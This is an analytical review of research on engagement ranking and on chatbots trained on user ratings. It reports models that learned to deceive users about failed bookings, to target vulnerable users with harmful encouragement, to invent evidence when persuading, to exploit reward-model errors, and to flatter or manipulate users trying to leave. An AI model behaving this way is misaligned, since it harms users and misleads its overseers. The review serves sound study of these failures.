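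There is good evidence that people respond to such rewards. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* analysed four large datasets and found that people's posting followed the same principles of reward learning that psychologists use to explain animal behaviour. In an experiment, changing how often people received rewards changed how soon they posted again, but this does not show that feedback changes what people write.

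In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues found that Twitter users were more likely to express outrage in future after receiving likes and shares for it. A ranking algorithm can increase this effect by showing outraged posts to more people, who then add more likes.

People also learn from what they see others post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled feeds with emotional, moralising posts that favoured the participant's own political side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which partly explained why they intended to write more of them. A bridging algorithm showed participants fewer of these posts but made them underestimate how common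 some of them were. The studies measured intentions, which people may not act on, but the results suggest that a feed can encourage people to express outrage even if they have never received likes for it.

Professional creators may respond more deliberately. Economists and computer scientists model this as a game in which creators compete for engagement by investing in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. In a simplified version, an article's score is its quality plus its tricks, and its value to the reader is its quality minus its tricks. Readers know what to expect and avoid articles with negative value.

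| Article | Quality | Tricks | Score | Value to reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pure clickbait | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 (readers avoid it) |

Readers learn from experience to avoid pure clickbait, but not articles that mix clickbait with useful content. The mixed article outranks the plain one, and readers gain nothing from reading it. The writer of the plain article can regain the top place only by adding clickbait. Better articles can include more clickbait before readers give up, so quality and clickbait may rise together. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier reached the same conclusion with a fuller model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) and found the same correlation in Twitter data.

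### Changes in supply

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, shows people which posts spread, and gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. Clementson gives this as a reason ranking could do serious harm even though experiments have had conflicting results on whether it changes individual users' beliefs.

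Those experiments can miss the effect of creators adapting to a ranking formula. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile before a platform adopts a new formula, and 14% are hostile a year later because creators have learned what it rewards. If hostile posts then make up 20% of the ranked feed and 14% of a chronological feed, a trial comparing the two will find a difference of 6 percentage points. But the formula has raised the hostile share of the ranked feed by at least 10 points compared with the old supply of posts, and it has also raised the hostile share of the chronological feed.

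The size of this effect on real platforms is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that ranking experiments have measured effects on viewers rather than producers, and that many publishers say they respond to ranking changes in ways these experiments don't capture. The Polish party, however, was describing its own behaviour when it blamed Facebook's 2018 change for its more negative posts. Reddit's communities also became more negative over time, for reasons that seem partly unrelated to algorithms.

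Creators could learn calmer habits in the same way. In the trial that hid toxic posts, people who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. If a platform stopped rewarding angry replies, some creators would probably stop writing posts to provoke them.

### Which adaptations are strong enough

Users' learning can stop exploitation only if it reduces engagement with harmful posts before creators find a substitute. This is most likely for clickbait, but a company that evaluates changes after two weeks may launch several new kinds of clickbait before readers have turned against the first.

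Strategic behaviour is much faster. Participants in the music experiment changed their behaviour within one short session, after reading a few words about the algorithm. Such behaviour could protect people who regret watching upsetting videos, if they remember that regret at the right moment. It does little about hostile posts that people enjoy, and a person can't protect their friends' feeds by managing their own.

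Changing a default is probably the strongest of these responses, because it doesn't depend on each user's effort or self-control. If enough of their audience stayed on the new default, creators in Australia would gain less from provoking replies, which could change what they learn to post. They would also have a new reason to post as often as possible, since a chronological feed favours whoever posted last.

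## Experiments that train language models on user feedback

A feed can only show what people have posted, so its supply of hostile material depends partly on creators learning what ranks well. A language model trained on user feedback writes the material itself, and each round of training shifts its writing towards what users reward. In experiments since 2024, models trained this way have learned to flatter and deceive users and to encourage harmful choices. There is much less evidence that they learn to frighten or anger people.

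### From a reaction to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process of training Meta's chatbot on user feedback. Users added a heart to about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies. The team selected a million replies so that a tenth had hearts, and used them to train a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one.

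The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. Reinforcement learning made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The team tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

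Other developers ask people to choose the better of two replies and train the reward model to score the chosen one higher.

In a live test, the smaller weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the larger weight raised it by 28%, to about 0.128% of replies. The chatbot became noticeably more cheerful. Optimizing for hearts, an approval signal, also taught it to say goodbye and end conversations rather than prolong them, because people often give a heart at the end of a chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the larger weight, and some conversations consisted of repeated farewells. Helpfulness scores fell by 16%.

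The weighted sum of predicted reactions resembles a value model, but tuning a language model differs from ranking a feed in two ways. The first of the four conditions for a harmful feed was a pool of items that contains threatening material, whereas a language model has no fixed pool and can write such material for anyone. It can also fit each reply to a person who has just described their situation, in a conversation that nobody else sees. The main limit is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of replies that the model already writes at least occasionally.

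### Users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users approve of harmful replies. Repeatedly deploying the chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so a second language model played the users and gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones.

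| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To report success falsely, or to talk users out of booking |
| Action advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

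These behaviours emerged within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

However, the researchers designed the simulated users to reward these replies. They call the action-advice setting unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action had a good experience. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to give harmful replies if users reward them, and that the model's original safety training did not prevent this. It cannot show how many real users would reward such replies.

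### Targeting two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval with harmful replies, while the rest preferred responsible advice. The chatbot received a short description of each user, which hinted at whether the person was gullible and dependent or made their own decisions.

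Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to the others. The result did not depend on describing those users as gullible. Invented approval rates show why such a small group can affect training:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
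| Responsible with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The chatbot's ratings would drop sharply if it encouraged everyone, but targeting gains approval from the users it targets without losing any from ordinary users. A company that tracked only the average would see approval rise by about one percentage point.

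Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about who will rate a reply, but it can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried adding standard safety examples to each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on general safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice. These tests were already a poor way to detect it, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

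The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Filtering often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this kind of harm.

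### Larger models, safer and less safe

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. For each model, the researchers measured how much more harmful its replies to gameable users were than its replies to the others, then correlated the largest gap during training with the model's size.

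| Setting | Clue that a user was gameable | Correlation between size and harm gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | A description of the user's character | −0.84 |
| Action advice | Writing that sought validation | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Writing that suggested fixed views | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk and more in the other two settings. To find out why, the team made the action-advice setting gradually more like therapy talk. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. Adding explicit character descriptions did not have a reliable effect. When the researchers also gave both groups the same writing style, the results came close to those for therapy talk. The larger models seem to have responded better to explicit reasons for caution, but they were also better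 at detecting and exploiting a subtle wish for approval.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training protected the larger chat models, based on a comparison they report only for therapy talk. Two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had not been tuned as chatbots, became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no harm. The conclusion is plausible, but turning a base model into a chatbot changes more than its safety, and those other changes could also explain the difference.

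The training method may explain why safety training helped more here than in the 2024 experiments. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so if a model almost never wrote a harmful reply, training rarely had one to reinforce. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst 10 of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if a user liked it.

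### Competing for an audience

In these experiments, one user rates a private conversation, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. They had instructions to stay faithful to the source. Twenty simulated people then chose between two versions of each message, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

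Another language model checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with comments, for Qwen and Llama models with about 8 billion parameters each.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
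| Unsupported figures in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsupported figures in social posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of social posts, while Llama's fell. The test for disinformation was also narrow, since it looked for numbers in the posts that were missing from the source article. In one example, the post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

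Most of the models' success must have come from something other than unsupported figures. The trained Qwen model's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, 7.5 points above an even split. The additional posts with unsupported figures made up about 3.1% of the total. Even if all of them had won, when each would otherwise have had an even chance, they would have added only about 1.6 points. Dishonesty could have been a side effect of writing more vivid posts.

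The simulated audience was also odd, and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with demographic profiles instead, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased, by averages of 19% and 18% relative to their starting rates. Unsupported figures in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

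The only test on real people covered sales pitches, not campaign statements or social posts. Thirty-eight participants chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the original model's 56.2% of the time. This confirms that the pitches became more appealing, but misleading claims had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, too little to explain the preference.

### Rewarding a change of mind

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiment, which found a larger increase in dishonesty. It used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One language model acted as the prosecutor and another as a juror, and the reward was how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims more reliably than in an open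 debate.

When the juror started out sceptical, the prosecutor invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. It also put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Honest strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest.

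Training a model to recognise its own fabrications made it nearly perfect at that task but barely reduced misconduct. Penalising dishonest and coercive strategies cut their number by more than half, but the model also changed the juror's belief much less. The best compromise combined penalties with explicit guidance and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model.

Models trained this way also influence real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and where it increased persuasiveness, it also made their claims less accurate. The paper attributes the gain to the models' rapid and strategic use of information.

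### Whether models learn to use threat

Models trained on private ratings mostly learn to reassure users. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful, and the action-advice model stopped mentioning dangers. The nearest thing to a threat in Williams and colleagues' settings was the discouraging remark about New York's weather, which the model used to avoid admitting that a booking had failed.

Tuning models on real people's ratings can also make them more sycophantic. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. On a ten-point scale, the two models that the team had tuned on the earlier ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the untuned ones for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants tended to prefer replies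 with more of both traits, though they valued specific answers more. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o also made the model too flattering.

Experiments with public audiences give more support to the negativity argument. Populist language increased for both of El and Zou's models and both audiences. In one example, the trained models described a "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", while the original had only praised the candidate for defending it. This makes sense if raters penalize hostility less when it targets an absent opponent than when it targets them. But the increases were about 6% to 25% of the starting rates, and the test counted charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be frightening.

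Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, describes tuning a language model on Upworthy's headline tests with real readers as the standard way to make the model's headlines more engaging. According to ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks "Why" Writes Better Headlines*, models trained to copy the winning headlines often overuse words such as "shocking" and "unbelievable". Those words promise a surprise, pleasant or unpleasant, so they suggest sensationalism more than threat. Their overuse also fits the earlier finding that fearful words lowered clicks at Upworthy.

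Wei and colleagues tracked 11 dishonest or coercive strategies in a persuasion experiment. Invention, misrepresentation and pressure to change beliefs increased more than the other strategies, which included threats against the listener.

The choice of signal limits all of these results. The critics' argument about feeds depends mainly on attention signals, such as replies and viewing time, but apart from the headline models, these experiments rewarded approval or persuasion. Even El and Zou's simulated social media users chose the post they would "like". The two kinds of signal can favour different models. In Kirk and colleagues' study, behavioural measures, such as which chatbot a person wrote to first, matched the person's stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A fairer test of the negativity argument would reward a model for the number of replies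 its posts receive, then measure how much fear and anger the posts express.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. In aggregate, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants, but they were poor at predicting individuals' preferences. They picked the same favourite as the real person 32% of the time, whereas two different measures of a real person's preferences agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

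Simulated users can therefore show which of several models people will like on average, but they provide weaker evidence about targeting, which depends on differences between individuals. They also avoided some of the subjects most likely to produce hostile replies. Real participants discussed abortion, immigration and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, while simulated users preferred general debates about topics such as remote work. Experiments with simulated users might miss much of the anger that real users would reward.

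In long conversations with real people, flattery from either side led to more flattery from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so in its next reply. An experiment with simulated users could therefore underestimate how far flattery escalates, even if its designers have exaggerated how many users reward bad advice.

GPT-4o given a written profile is a fairly crude simulator of a user. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on records of real conversations to produce private reactions and ratings as well as messages. These simulators matched separate AI judges as a source of rewards for training assistants, using less than half the computation. If developers adopt this method, simulated users will help determine how assistants treat real people, and assistants can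 learn to exploit any vulnerability in the simulators.

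## Chatbots in use that are tuned on ratings or engagement

Two companies have described this kind of training in products with millions of users. OpenAI explained why an update to ChatGPT went wrong, and Meta explained how it made its chatbots more engaging. Outside researchers have studied chat logs and tested companion apps, which shows how chatbots behave but not how their makers trained them.

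### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI attributed all of this to the model's tendency to please. The model was presumably agreeing with people's grievances, whereas a hostile post in a feed provokes grievances.

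OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

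Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.7.

| Reward used in training | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary signal only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal added at half weight | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Primary signal weakened by 30% | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Both changes | 0.69 | 0.70 |

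Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, but the two together reverse the order.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small live test seemed to like the new model, but that test was unlikely to expose the fault because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the training had also rewarded. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

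By Sunday, April 27, the company had seen the problem in early use and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let personality or deception problems block a launch even when the live test looks good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

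The explanation fits the experiments in which approval ratings taught models to flatter. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much those ratings contributed. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It is clearer that users' approval in a short trial failed to reveal a fault that the company recognised within days of the launch.

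### How Meta made its characters more engaging

Researchers were training chatbots on real conversations well before 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) cites methods that learned from conversation logs in 2019, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in 2023, and the length of responses in 2024. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have attracted many users, but their developers have disclosed little about how they train the chatbots.

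Nie and colleagues describe their own methods in much more detail. Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. After the public launch, each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. The team collects recent conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates.
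2. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases.
3. The team trains a reward model to predict the annotators' choices.
4. The chatbot writes several replies to each of many recent prompts. The team fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring replies, then uses reinforcement learning to raise its scores further.
5. A seven-day live test compares the new version with the current one, usually on 10% of traffic each.

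The main reward therefore came from annotators' opinions about what was engaging, while users' behaviour determined whether a version had succeeded. The live tests used two measures:

breadth = average share of the test's periods in which a person engaged at all

depth = total engagement / number of people who engaged at least once

Nie and colleagues define the engagement in the second formula only as an aggregate measure, so it could be messages or minutes.

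Depth alone can mislead. If 50 people send 20 messages each, depth is 20 messages per person. If a better chatbot attracts ten more people who send two messages each, depth falls to 17, even though the original 50 people send as many messages as before.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 increased both the breadth and depth of engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some gains came from features other than conversation. Breadth rose by 2.1% when the chatbot began sending unrequested pictures, though that version included other improvements.

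Version 12 was the exception, with breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9%, so an influx of casual users can't explain the drop. The reward model built from user traffic had scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but another built from internal chats did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited errors in the first reward model, much as in the laboratory experiments where a proxy score kept rising while the true score fell. Afterwards they aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning.

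Engagement training made these characters more cheerful. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%. This is evidence against the idea that a system built to maximize engagement must become alarming or hostile, but it is limited because the annotators followed Meta's guidelines and the team corrected habits it disliked. The paper also doesn't report whether users became dependent on the characters or regretted the time they spent, and seven days is too short to learn much about either.

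### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

The team also built models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a person would send another message within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, ranking versions of the chatbot by these two predictions gave much the same order as the annotator-based reward model. But Nie and colleagues judged such predictions unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning.

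One problem with ratings is their timing. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over useful questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a chat, where thanks, good-nights and flattery are common. In a separate experiment, a chatbot trained on Meta's heart reactions learned to say goodbye for a similar reason.

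The predictions also depended too much on context. Romantic role-play and requests for images, for example, attract different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a model can predict reactions fairly well from the type of task, without evaluating the reply. The user's earlier mood also makes reactions predictable, since a user who was just pleased is likely to react well to the next message too.

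These context effects partly cancel out when training compares several replies to the same prompt, because the replies share a task and history. But a predictor that relies on context will still be poor at telling those replies apart, and the chatbot can gain reward from the predictor's remaining errors.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for any of these biases, and most of their examples concern thumbs-up ratings. They still used both predictions as extra scores when choosing replies for fine-tuning, so users' reactions continued to influence the chatbot, but less directly.

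Training a chatbot on whether the user sends another message should have the opposite effect from training it on thumbs-up at the end of a chat. When a user says good night, a polite farewell that lets them leave counts as a failure, while a reply that keeps them talking counts as a success.

### When users try to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

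They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation.

To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

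| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
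| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The promise of one more thing worked best and did not make people more likely to want to quit. Like a clickbait headline, it keeps people's attention by leaving something out. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

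Most of the other replies kept people in the chat but also made them angry. People who reported more anger wrote more messages and more words, some of them to tell the chatbot off, though they did not stay longer. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many also stayed polite, including one who offered to come back that evening.

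A chatbot trained to keep users talking would be rewarded for all of these messages, including the complaints, just as X's ranking formula rewarded posts for angry replies. The experiments are the most direct evidence that a chatbot can gain engagement by provoking its user. The effect is small in absolute terms, at less than a minute and a half of extra time, and the experiments did not test whether people would put up with such replies for weeks.

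De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. In their data, the most effective tactic made up less than a sixth of the manipulative replies, which is a slight reason to doubt that the apps had learned to maximize how long users stay after saying goodbye. Some of the apps also offer characters made by users, who may have intended some of them to be clingy.

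### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Some people have developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots that encouraged their beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot's model, it was usually GPT-4o. They used a language model to label messages with 28 codes, such as "romantic interest" or "claims to be sentient".

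More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots told users their ideas were very important, and when one user believed he could travel faster than light, a chatbot compared him to Einstein. In all but one log, the chatbots presented themselves as having feelings or being sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages.

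To find out what preceded long conversations, the team fitted a separate regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + *b*₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over)

Raising *e* to the power *b*₁ gives the ratio of how much conversation remains after messages with the code to how much remains after other messages at the same relative point. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it. Conversations also continued longer after claims of sentience and of great significance.

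This does not show that romantic messages prolonged the conversations. People who are already infatuated are likely both to write such messages and to keep talking. The regression also doesn't adjust for differences between users, which were large. Among people with more than one conversation, each person's median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages, and one person supplied almost a third of all the messages. If the more romantic users tended to have longer conversations, the ratio would exceed 1 even if romance had no effect.

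The logs provide even less evidence about the effects of training, because the researchers had no otherwise identical chatbot without engagement or approval training for comparison, and chatbots can also pick up romantic language from fiction or the user's messages. Every participant had reported harm or had a relative who did, and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common such spirals are.

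The logs contain some evidence that chatbots encouraged hostility. When users expressed violent thoughts, the labels suggest that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts within three messages in about a third of cases. But only 82 user messages expressed such thoughts, and when people checked ten chatbot messages that the program had labelled as encouraging violence, they agreed with three of the labels. By comparison, they agreed with 11 of the 12 labels they checked for the chatbots' romantic messages.

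### Whether subscriptions remove the incentive

A company that sells advertising in a feed earns more when people scroll for longer. A chatbot subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no extra money by talking for longer, and the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. On this argument, a company that sells subscriptions should want its chatbot to solve the problem quickly. That incentive would be weaker if the chatbot showed advertisements.

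OpenAI made a similar case in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It argued that people would subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT helped them. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said it also paid attention to whether users came back each day, week or month.

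Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that retention targets and usage-based pricing still reward continued interaction when a person would be better off with less of it. Their argument concerns incentives, and they do not measure the effect. It is reasonable because subscribers, like users of a feed, can keep returning to a service that serves them badly. For example, if someone consults a chatbot every day about an imaginary discovery in physics, their frequent use could be mistaken for satisfaction.

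The companion apps provide little evidence that advertising explains differences in how often they use manipulative farewells. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues tested them. Two of these had the highest rates of manipulative farewells among the five apps tested, and the third had the lowest. Replika and Character.ai, which earned money from paid features, fell in between. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of other differences between them.

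The subscription argument is also only about the time people spend with a chatbot. A company that charges a flat fee still wants customers to like the product, so it has as much reason as any other to train on their ratings. The GPT-4o update went wrong because of that kind of signal, and a chatbot can flatter someone even in a two-minute conversation. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode trained and tested for outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals, though they acknowledge that these are hard to measure.
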